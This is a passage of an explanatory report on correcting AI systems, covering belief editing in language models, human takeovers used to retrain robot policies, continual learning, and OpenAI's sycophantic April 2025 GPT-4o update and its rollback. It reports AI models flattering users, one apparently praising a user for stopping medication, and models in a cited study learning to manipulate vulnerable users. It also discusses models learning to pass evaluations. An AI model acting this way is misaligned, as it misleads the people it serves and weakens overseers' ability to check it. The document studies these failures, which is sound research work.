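Suppose 70 per cent of the people from an architecture school are architects, and 10 per cent of those from an arts college are. The model gives a 90 per cent probability that Arthur Green went to the arts college and 10 per cent that he went to the architecture school. The probability that he is an architect is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16. If an edit raises the probability that he went to the architecture school to 95 per cent, the probability that he is an architect rises to 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67. "Architect" becomes the most probable answer, although the edit was not about his job.

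Hase and colleagues made the same edits to the transformer with rank-1 LoRA, the smallest possible LoRA update, using 40 gradient steps per edit. They had 5,000 test cases. The results below are for edits that should have changed the answer to a related question. The error is the average gap between the transformer's probability and the Bayesian probability.

| Statement tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
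|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited statement | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| A related fact about the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same kind of fact about another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| A related kind of fact about another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The transformer learned every edited statement and left other subjects almost untouched, but it gave the right answer about related facts in 1 per cent of cases. In one example, changing a woman's school should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the transformer did not make that change. A developer who tested only the edited statement and some unrelated ones would have judged these edits successful.

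The team also tried edits that repaired real mistakes, where the transformer had failed to learn a fact in the corpus. Accuracy on the repaired facts rose from 0 to 1.00, and accuracy on related facts fell only from 1.00 to 0.97. The related answers were already right and the edits only had to preserve them, so this much better result doesn't show that edits can change related answers correctly.

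### Checking the answers against each other

Probabilities can also be wrong in a way that needs no ideal reasoner to detect. Write $P(A)$ for the probability that the transformer continues "A is" with "true". A coherent reasoner that treats $A$ and $B$ as independent should satisfy

$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A), \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)P(B),$$

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A)P(B).$$

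An ideal reasoner should also give a statement the same probability whether it completes the sentence itself or judges it as true. Hase and colleagues found that the average gap between these two probabilities grew from 0.40 to 0.52 over all edits. A transformer could thus learn to complete the sentence about the woman's new school without also judging the sentence to be true. An assistant with this fault might stop recommending a dangerous mixture but still tell a user who asks that the mixture is safe.

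The other gaps were 0.22 for "not", 0.34 for "and" and 0.21 for "or" before the edits, and only the gap for "not" changed afterwards, by 0.01. This incoherence existed before the edits, apparently because the transformer had memorised sentences containing these words without learning what the words mean. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their model lacks basic logical abilities that larger ones have, and that editing a larger model might work better.

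The 1 per cent figure also depends on how evidence works in the synthetic world. The Bayesian model uses the sentences about people's jobs only to learn which jobs go with which schools. When a woman's school changes, the model infers her job from the new school and ignores what the corpus said about her own job. Most people who learned that a colleague had attended a different university would not start to doubt what she does for a living. A transformer that had memorised her job would therefore fail this test without being obviously unreasonable. The experiment shows that the edits did not carry over to a statistically linked fact, but real corrections may depend on stronger links.

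### What a safety correction would need to specify

Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems with editing models. Five concern the goal of editing. The right conclusion depends on a model's background beliefs, an edit may fit many possible worlds, some edits have consequences that nobody can list, edit requests lack context, and keeping beliefs coherent takes computation that the model could use for other tasks. Three concern how edits are tested. People struggle to estimate how likely one fact makes another, many test statements are vague, and most benchmarks replace truths with falsehoods, which earlier work found easier than correcting errors. Four concern whether a model has beliefs that can be revised. It may imitate many speakers, store text like a database, lack a learned way of revising beliefs, or express its confidence in two ways that an edit can confuse.

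Leaving out the source of an edit request matters for safety because the same edit can repair a model or sabotage it. Overseers want a model to accept their corrections, but also to resist an attacker who fine-tunes away its refusals and to doubt a user who insists that a dangerous dose is harmless. A company can partly address this by controlling who may change the weights, but within a conversation the model has to judge the claim itself. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from sources that have proved informative, but often rely on poor signs of trustworthiness.

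The consequences of a correction are harder to determine. If a newly discovered animal turns out to be a vertebrate, even experts may disagree about how likely it is to be venomous. One response is to write the consequences down, as *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) does by describing each new fact, with its background and implications, in a document of several paragraphs. This gives the model far more to learn from than a single sentence would, but whoever writes the document still has to decide what the consequences are.

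There is also little reason to expect a few gradient steps to imitate careful revision. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text and preference training uses a fixed set of labels, so neither requires a model to take in a new fact and work out what else must change. Models struggle with this even when the new fact is in the prompt and the weights stay frozen. *DeltaLogic* (2026) tests small models on logic problems before and after changing a premise. A model with 1.7 billion weights solved 67 per cent of the original problems but only 47 per cent of the revised ones. A smaller model reached 40 per cent on the revised problems by never committing to an answer. That comparison used only 30 problems, so the exact percentages mean little.

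### Whether there are beliefs to revise

Hase and colleagues' most basic worry is that a language model may have no single set of beliefs to correct. It has learned from text by millions of people who disagree and can continue a text in the voice of any of them. An edit may therefore change what the model writes as a helpful assistant but not what it writes as a character in a thriller.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask when a model's internal states would count as beliefs. In their view, a belief does more than carry information, as tracks in the snow do, because a belief is defective if it is false. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, including false text, so they conclude that a model with only this training does not generally have beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards true answers can give the model's states a new standard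 of correctness, and those states may then be beliefs. They acknowledge the difficulty that human raters reward what they think is true, which may differ from what is true.

They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a statement $p$. Ask whether $p$ is the case, add up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, $a(p)$, and of disagreeing, $d(p)$, and compute

$$\text{credence}(p) = \frac{a(p)}{a(p) + d(p)}.$$

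If a model agrees with probability 0.6, disagrees with probability 0.2 and otherwise avoids the question, its credence is 0.75. The measure fails for a model that can lie, because it relies on the model's own answers.

On this account, an edit is imposed on a model from outside rather than inferred by the model from evidence. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained for truthfulness should still be coherent after a change, whatever caused it. Developers can therefore test an edited model for contradictions without deciding whether it revised its beliefs rationally. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model's apparent beliefs can vary with context and role-play, even after training meant to implant them, so developers would have to repeat the tests in many settings.

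### Larger models and richer training

Slocum and colleagues tested whether larger models take in new facts more deeply. They used Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, about 800 times as many as the transformer in the synthetic world. They gave it 24 false facts, one at a time, and compared a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit (a recent weight-editing method), and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true.

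AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often changed one aspect of a fact in the model without changing its consequences, so larger models still had the problem that Hase and colleagues found. The prompt influenced related tasks, but the model often gave up the claim when challenged. Fine-tuning on documents worked best. A model trained to treat 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes used that figure when writing code for a smart oven, and took it into account when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Fine-tuned models also kept most of the facts through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

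This is good evidence that training can sometimes produce a well-connected change. It is weaker evidence that the model revises its own beliefs, because another language model had already worked out many of the implications and written them into the documents. Training on varied documents also generalised better than training on paraphrases of a single description. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. Slocum and colleagues studied isolated facts, while many safety corrections concern what a model should do.

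Document training can also disturb unrelated behaviour. The model brought up the new fact in answer to unrelated questions unless the training data included an equal number of ordinary web pages and a special marker before each synthetic document. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, even though they scored normally on three standard tests of ability.

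Their alternative is to train a model once to treat any fact inside a special tag in its prompt as something it already knows. They measured how often an eight-billion-parameter model acted on new false facts without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9 per cent before training to 65 per cent after training on 100 other facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. When challenged, the model abandoned a fact more easily than a model trained on that specific fact.

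An overseer could in principle withdraw such a correction by deleting a line from the prompt, but whether this works depends on the training. At the two higher learning rates Sutradhar and Roger tried, the model began asserting false facts even without the tag, so deleting the line would not have withdrawn the correction. They recommend the method for research on model behaviour, not for deployed systems.

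## Robots corrected by people who take over the controls

A language model can give one wrong answer and still get the next question right, but a robot's mistakes affect its later decisions because each action changes what its cameras show next. If a delivery robot turns too early and ends up against a door frame, its policy has to choose the next movement from a position that may not be in its training data.

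Developers often train robot policies to imitate an expert, a method called behavioural cloning. The expert performs the task while a program records the sensor readings and the expert's actions, and the policy learns to predict the actions from the readings. When a deployed policy makes a mistake, a person can take over the controls, and the recording of the takeover can serve as new training data.

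### How small errors accumulate

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each bad step costs at most 1 point. In situations the expert visited, the policy disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ at each step. A single mistake can take the policy into an unfamiliar situation, where it may go wrong at every remaining step. It has $T$ opportunities to make the first mistake and up to $T$ steps to lose afterwards, which gives the bound

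$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi$ is the cloned policy and $\pi^*$ is the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the cost does grow this fast in some tasks. If $\epsilon$ is 0.00001, the bound allows 10 extra points of cost over 1,000 steps, but 1,000 extra points over 10,000 steps.

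More demonstrations may not improve a cloned policy. Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer a kart by imitating an expert, in a racing game where the kart can fall off a floating track. The policy did not improve as they added laps, because the expert's laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so the cloned policy had no examples of how to get away from an obstacle and often got stuck against one.

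### Labels for the situations the policy reaches

The remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows.

1. The expert performs the task, and a program trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The policy performs the task itself while the program records the situations it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action he or she would have taken.
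4. The program adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. The team repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that performs best in validation.

The expert can also control some steps in early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

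$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

The number $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can worsen performance on the task if the expert takes over right afterwards. The last term stays bounded as the task gets longer.

The factor $uT$ comes from comparing runs in which the policy controls the first $k$ steps and the expert finishes the task. Raising $k$ by one gives the policy one more action, which adds at most $u$ to the total loss, and only when the policy and the expert disagree. Over all $T$ steps, the added loss is at most $uT$ times the probability that they disagree in the situations the policy itself reaches.

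If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. The guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, which matter most for safety.

The proof also assumes that the expert labels every situation the policy visits and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Such losses are common for linear controllers, which Ross and colleagues used, but the loss of a deep neural network is not generally strongly convex. The term $\epsilon_N$ is small only if some policy of the chosen type can imitate the expert in all the collected situations. In the kart game, DAgger added about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never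 fell off the track.

Standard DAgger retrains on all the data collected so far in every round. Its proof also covers other learning methods, including some that update the current policy using only the newest batch, as long as their average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy. Neural networks are not guaranteed to meet this condition, and training one on only the newest corrections risks making it forget the earlier ones.

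### Letting the person decide when to intervene

People find it awkward to label actions for DAgger. A driver who turns a steering wheel that does not move the car gets no feedback and may steer differently from usual. If control passes back and forth at random, the car seems to respond late, and the driver may overcorrect. The method also lets a half-trained policy control a moving vehicle.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets a human expert decide when to take control. The policy drives a car until the expert sees that it has entered an unsafe situation. The expert then takes over, brings the car back to safety without interruption and returns control. The program records labels only during these recoveries, adds them to the existing data and trains the next policy on all of it.

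Kelly and colleagues tested the human-gated method on a road with stationary cars to steer around. Each policy began with 10,000 labels from ordinary demonstrations, followed by five rounds of about 2,000 labels. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, the DAgger policy left the road once and collided once, and the human-gated policy did neither. They warn that there was too little driving to draw firm statistical conclusions.

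The new method loses part of the theoretical guarantee because the expert no longer labels every situation the policy reaches. It also depends on the expert noticing danger in time, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations.

### A frozen policy with a learned correction

Both versions of DAgger replace the policy in each round. *CueLearner* (Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) instead freezes the policy and trains a small second network to adjust its actions. The feedback can be as simple as "more to the left", so the person does not have to demonstrate the right action.

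The correction network $\phi$ takes the situation $s$ and the proposed action $a_k$ and predicts how to improve the action:

$$a_{k+1} = a_k + \phi(s, a_k).$$

If the policy proposes a heading of 40 degrees, the network might subtract 8 degrees, then 3, then almost nothing, and the robot would move at a heading of 29 degrees. The program stops when the changes become small or it reaches a set number of repetitions. It also limits how far the final action can be from the original one. Schiavi and colleagues collect feedback in rounds, as in DAgger, because the corrected actions differ from those in the first batch of feedback.

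One of their tasks was to steer a simulated four-legged robot to a goal using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Rotating the lidar readings by 15 degrees lowered the robot's success rate from 93 to 72 per cent and raised its collision rate from 2 to 24 per cent. With 500 feedback labels, success recovered to 82 per cent and collisions fell to 15 per cent.

Another test taught the policy a preference about which side to pass obstacles on, rather than correcting a fault. The original policy passed on the left and right equally often. After about 500 labels, the updated policy passed on the requested side 96 per cent of the time and was no less successful.

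The method failed when the robot moved to a very different building with doorways and narrow corridors. The table below gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets. The planner, a program that calculates good headings, shows what corrections of each size could achieve. Without correction, the policy succeeded in 68 per cent of attempts and collided in 4 per cent.

| Source of corrections | Up to 60 degrees | Up to 180 degrees |
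|---|---|---|
| Learned correction network | 65% (8%) | 61% (21%) |
| Planner | 73% (3%) | 93% (3%) |

The planner needed large corrections to solve the task, but the learned network did more harm when larger corrections were allowed. Schiavi and colleagues conclude that their method suits local adjustments. In a simulated billiards task, the network adapted roughly ten times faster than further reinforcement learning, but the limit on its corrections kept it from recovering all the lost performance, which the slower method eventually did.

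Switching off the correction network restores the original policy exactly, and the limit on the network's output bounds how much it can change any one action. Even with this limit, the network can adjust actions in every situation, including ones the feedback never covered.

There is less evidence for its use with people, because programs supplied the labels in all these adaptation tests. Schiavi and colleagues collected 500 labels by hand in under 40 minutes, but they used them to train a new navigation policy rather than to repair an existing one. The new policy then ran on a real robot.

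### Corrections and practice on working robots

*π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot's arms. The training method, RECAP, trains the policy on both human takeovers and the robot's own attempts.

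Using the robot's own attempts raises a problem, since many of them contain mistakes. Physical Intelligence points out that a policy trained simply to copy its past behaviour would learn to repeat them. RECAP therefore labels each attempt as a success or failure and trains a second network, the value function, to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete. The advantage of an action compares that prediction with what happened next:

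$$A = \sum_{i=t}^{t+n-1} r_i + V(o_{t+n}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $V$ is the negative of the predicted number of remaining steps, and each reward $r_i$ is −1. Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps to finish a cardboard box. Ten steps later it predicts 85, so the robot is five steps ahead of the original prediction and the advantage is −10 − 85 + 100 = 5. If the robot had bent the cardboard and the new prediction were 130, the advantage would be −40. Failed attempts carry a large extra penalty.

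RECAP uses a value function's predictions to score each action, marks actions above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative, then trains the policy on all of them with the mark as an additional input. When the robot is operating, the policy receives the positive mark, which makes it favour the better actions. RECAP marks every human correction as positive, whatever the value function predicts.

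In each of two rounds, the team collected 600 box assembly attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. After the second round, the robot completed twice as many boxes per hour as before the first. It folded and labelled boxes within the time limit in about 90 per cent of attempts. On espresso making and varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The company ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight and used the box robot for real packaging in a factory. These are the company's own results. The box experiment combined takeovers with practice, so it does not show how much the takeovers contributed.

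The team made the clearest repair without any takeovers. The policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, so the team counted only shirts with the collar up as successes and collected 600 attempts in each of two rounds. The resulting policy succeeded 97 per cent of the time. People may not need to demonstrate a correction when they can reliably judge the result of an attempt.

After each round, Amin and colleagues return to the same pre-trained weights and fine-tune them on all the data collected for the task. They found that this helped avoid drift over several rounds. It should also make a bad correction easier to withdraw, since developers could delete its recordings and repeat the fine-tuning. The resulting policy would not be exactly the same as if the correction had never been made, because later recordings come from robots that the correction had already influenced.

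### What takeover data leaves out

People often intervene late. Under Kelly and colleagues' rule, the expert takes over only after the policy has entered an unsafe situation. A car travelling at 20 metres a second covers 30 metres before the first corrective label if its driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. The new data would show how to steer back from the edge of the road, but not how to avoid drifting there. A value function can help by giving the earlier actions a low advantage, provided that its value estimates fall as the car drifts.

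Takeover data also depends on when the supervisor chooses to intervene. A cautious supervisor may take over whenever a robot approaches a glass, while another waits until it touches the glass, so the same policy produces different data under each. The supervisor may see things that the policy cannot. If a driver brakes for a cyclist outside the view of the car's sensors, the recording pairs braking with an apparently empty road, and training on it could teach the policy to brake on empty roads.

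Even one person's corrections can conflict. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) notes that experts may act differently in the same situation because they also respond to what happened earlier. If half the corrections pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy trained to predict their average will drive straight into it. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that takeovers are disruptive and that even experts cannot guarantee consistent quality. RECAP marks every correction as positive, which assumes the expert's actions are always good.

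The absence of a takeover is harder to interpret. The supervisor may have approved of the action, missed the danger or decided that a small mistake was not worth an interruption. Suppose a fraction $p$ of actions are unsafe, and the supervisor catches a fraction $c$ of them and never interrupts a safe one. Then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{no takeover}) = \frac{p(1-c)}{1-pc}.$$

If 5 per cent of actions are unsafe and the supervisor catches 60 per cent of those, about 2 per cent of the uninterrupted actions are still unsafe. Training that treated every uninterrupted action as approved would reinforce the mistakes the supervisor tends to miss.

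This bias can also affect safety monitoring. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks together and used the networks' disagreement to measure the policy's uncertainty. They set a warning threshold from the uncertainty recorded when experts took over. In simulation, collisions were 12 times as frequent when the car started in situations above the threshold as in those below it. But if uncertainty rises as the car gets into trouble, late takeovers will make the threshold too high.

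Judging complete attempts, as RECAP does, avoids treating the absence of a correction as approval. But raters still judge only what they look for. Unless they also check for safety, they could count an attempt as a success when the robot folds a shirt quickly but passes its arm close to someone's face.

### Whether a deployed policy should keep learning

If supervisors keep supplying corrections, a developer could update the policy continually instead of waiting for the next release. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many deployed systems should be updated this way. Their claim applies to what they call measurable deployment, where the policy cannot be perfect but a trustworthy reward signal remains available after release. They give four reasons why a fixed policy falls behind.

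- The policy's own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system alters its users' tastes.
- The surroundings also change for other reasons, such as wear in a robot's joints.
- People change their goals or safety requirements.
- New situations arise that training did not cover.

Their strongest practical example is Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers train it on users' responses and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. One update led to 21 per cent fewer suggestions and a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. The ride-hailing company Lyft used continuous learning to match drivers with passengers, and earned over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

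In a small simulation, Behdin and colleagues had a program swing a pendulum upright while rust gradually stiffened its joint. A policy that kept learning continued to succeed, but copies saved every 30,000 steps and then frozen did worse as the friction rose. The gap presumably depends on how quickly rust builds up between copies, so the experiment supports frequent updates more directly than continuous ones.

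In January 2026, months before the position paper, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative raised the opposing concern that if a model learns from its users, a safety institute's report on the version it tested gradually stops applying. For example, if a coding assistant learns from user satisfaction and most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, it may learn to give way whenever someone objects. This can happen without an attacker, and the same updates can change the weights that store the safety training. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the initiative offers no measurements of how quickly an evaluation would become outdated.

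Behdin and colleagues answer the general safety objection by arguing that fixed policies are not a safe alternative, because they either degrade or need human intervention. The lidar experiment supports the claim that they degrade. The robot's collision rate rose from 2 to 24 per cent when the sensor readings shifted, even though its policy had not changed. A safety evaluation therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the policy, and freezing the weights keeps only the policy constant.

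But a policy that needs to adapt may still need a check on its updates. Cursor's reward arrives almost immediately, and a programmer can easily reject a bad suggestion. A robot may injure someone only once in many thousands of hours, so its reward signal could look good until the accident. A reward signal can also miss harm altogether, as when a programmer accepts code with a security flaw. Requiring a trustworthy reward therefore excludes many of the cases where safety is hardest to judge.

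Continuous tests of a changing policy can stop measuring its safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that evaluations may become part of the training data, so that the model learns to pass them rather than to be safe. Similarly, if developers train a robot to reduce takeovers and then use the takeover rate as evidence that it is safe, they cannot tell whether it has become safer or now makes mistakes that supervisors don't notice.

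Both sides propose safeguards. Behdin and colleagues recommend continual monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can activate if the learner behaves unexpectedly. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what the model has learned and limiting how far it may drift before someone tests it again. Limiting only how far the weights move would be a poor safeguard, since a small change can alter an important decision. CueLearner's limit on each action is easier to interpret, though even a small change of heading can cause a collision.

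Even Cursor releases separate versions, though each may last only a couple of hours, so in principle its developers can test one before the next replaces it. In practice, the tests have to fit into that interval, and tests for rare accidents usually need far longer. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that RECAP's cycle of collecting data, updating the policy and trying it on the robot leaves room for independent validation between versions. The box experiment shows why this is useful. Its first round raised the success rate but reduced the number of boxes completed per hour. Amin and colleagues say they chose this cycle for convenience, and they regard updating the policy in real time as a promising next step.

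## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its withdrawal

Cursor's developers train their policy on whether programmers accept its suggestions, and OpenAI gets a similar signal when ChatGPT users click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. In April 2025 OpenAI used these clicks as an extra reward in an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

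Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied view even when the facts or good judgement contradict it. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to tell a user it was "proud" of them for coming off their medication. OpenAI says in a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

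### How OpenAI made the update

OpenAI updates GPT-4o by partially retraining it. The company starts from a pre-trained base model, fine-tunes it on ideal replies written by people or other models, and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour.

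Engineers test many small changes to this procedure separately and then combine them in one model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users. Staff called the most popular version HH. The article draws on a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

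### What the checks missed

HH did well on most of OpenAI's checks. The offline evaluations, which use prepared questions to test skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which small groups of users receive different versions and the company compares their reactions. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with users seeking help to do harm. Sycophantic replies may harm users who have no such intent, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy.

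Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says they were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to favourable user data than to its experts' warning when it decided to launch.

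Those numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because the A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and training had just rewarded the model for improving those ratings. Averages can also hide harm to a minority of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly towards everyone else.

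### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

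The company had three kinds of remedy available, and it eventually used all of them.

| Remedy | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours | Every conversation, but with a limited effect on behaviour | The model still has the weights that favour flattery |
| Earlier version | About a day | Everything the update changed | Improvements disappear and older faults return |
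| New training | Over three months, as part of GPT-5 | The weights themselves | Other behaviour can change too; some users found GPT-5 cold |

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared the system prompts from before and after the Sunday change. The old prompt instructed the model to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one instructed it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the old wording as the cause of the sycophancy and regarded the new prompt as a temporary workaround. OpenAI says the change reduced much of the harm, but gives no measurement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as easy to modify but less powerful than changes in post-training.

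OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones it wanted. For a neural policy, a document like the Model Spec only guides the people who choose the training data and rewards, and does not determine the model's answers as a written rule in a rule base would.

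The rollback removed the whole April update, including any improvements. Because the changes shared one set of weights, OpenAI could not withdraw the new reward and keep the fresher data, as a truth maintenance system can withdraw a single premise and keep the others. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which staff called GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was too flattering as well, but OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company also adjusted the system prompt of the model it left in service.

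The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. The reporting does not establish how much any one version contributed, but it shows why returning to the earlier version, GG, was not enough to resolve the problem.

For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy during post-training and used the score as a reward. On prepared conversations, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 for sycophancy and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent less common for paying ones. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new reward. If OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, the model may also have partly learned to satisfy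 that grader.

The pressure that had favoured HH in the A/B tests persisted after OpenAI released a safer model. Some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and customers can now choose a friendlier personality.

### How an extra reward can favour flattery

OpenAI believes that the April changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose the training program combines two rewards for a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$:

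$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y).$$

Here $r_1$ is the primary reward, $r_2$ is the reward from user feedback, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ add up to 1. In a hypothetical example, a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. A frank answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.3 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9.

| Weights (primary, user feedback) | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
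|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The two answers tie at equal weights, and the flattering answer wins once user feedback counts for more than half. Changes that each look harmless alone can together reverse the result. Suppose the primary weight starts at 0.6 and three separate changes each lower its effective value by 0.05. Any one of them alone lowers it to 0.55, and the frank answer still wins. All three lower it to 0.45, and the flattering answer wins by 0.675 to 0.615.

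Reinforcement learning can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual arrangement, in which training seeks high reward but penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The ideal solution is

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

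where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\beta$ is how strongly training favours reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the model in the example starts out giving the two answers equally often. At weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.12. If $\beta$ is 10, its odds grow by a factor of $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, and the model flatters 77 per cent of the time. If $\beta$ is 20, the figure is 92 per cent. A model that started out flattering only 1 per cent of the time would reach about 3 per cent at the lower setting, so a model that is already confident in its own judgement is much harder to shift.

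Shapira and colleagues prove that sycophancy rises when agreeable replies are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward replies. They also derive a penalty on agreement that stops this rise while otherwise changing the trained policy as little as possible.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, as happens with thumbs-up clicks. A user who has just proposed a business plan, for example, is unlikely to judge the answer neutrally and may reward agreement. Lambert also infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the clicks, and that this reward model was too easy for the policy to exploit.

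Meta has published measurements from a similar experiment. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which replies from the company's chatbot would receive a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight for hearts but the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

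| Weight for hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts, by similar amounts. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and the version with the highest weight on hearts began to say goodbye when users were not leaving. The reward model also sometimes penalised valid refusals, since users seldom give a heart after a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such examples out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead.

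One round of this training took 256 GPUs one to two days. Computing time alone therefore need not make another round a slow fix, but the developer also has to decide what to reward and then test the result.

### Suspected and established causes

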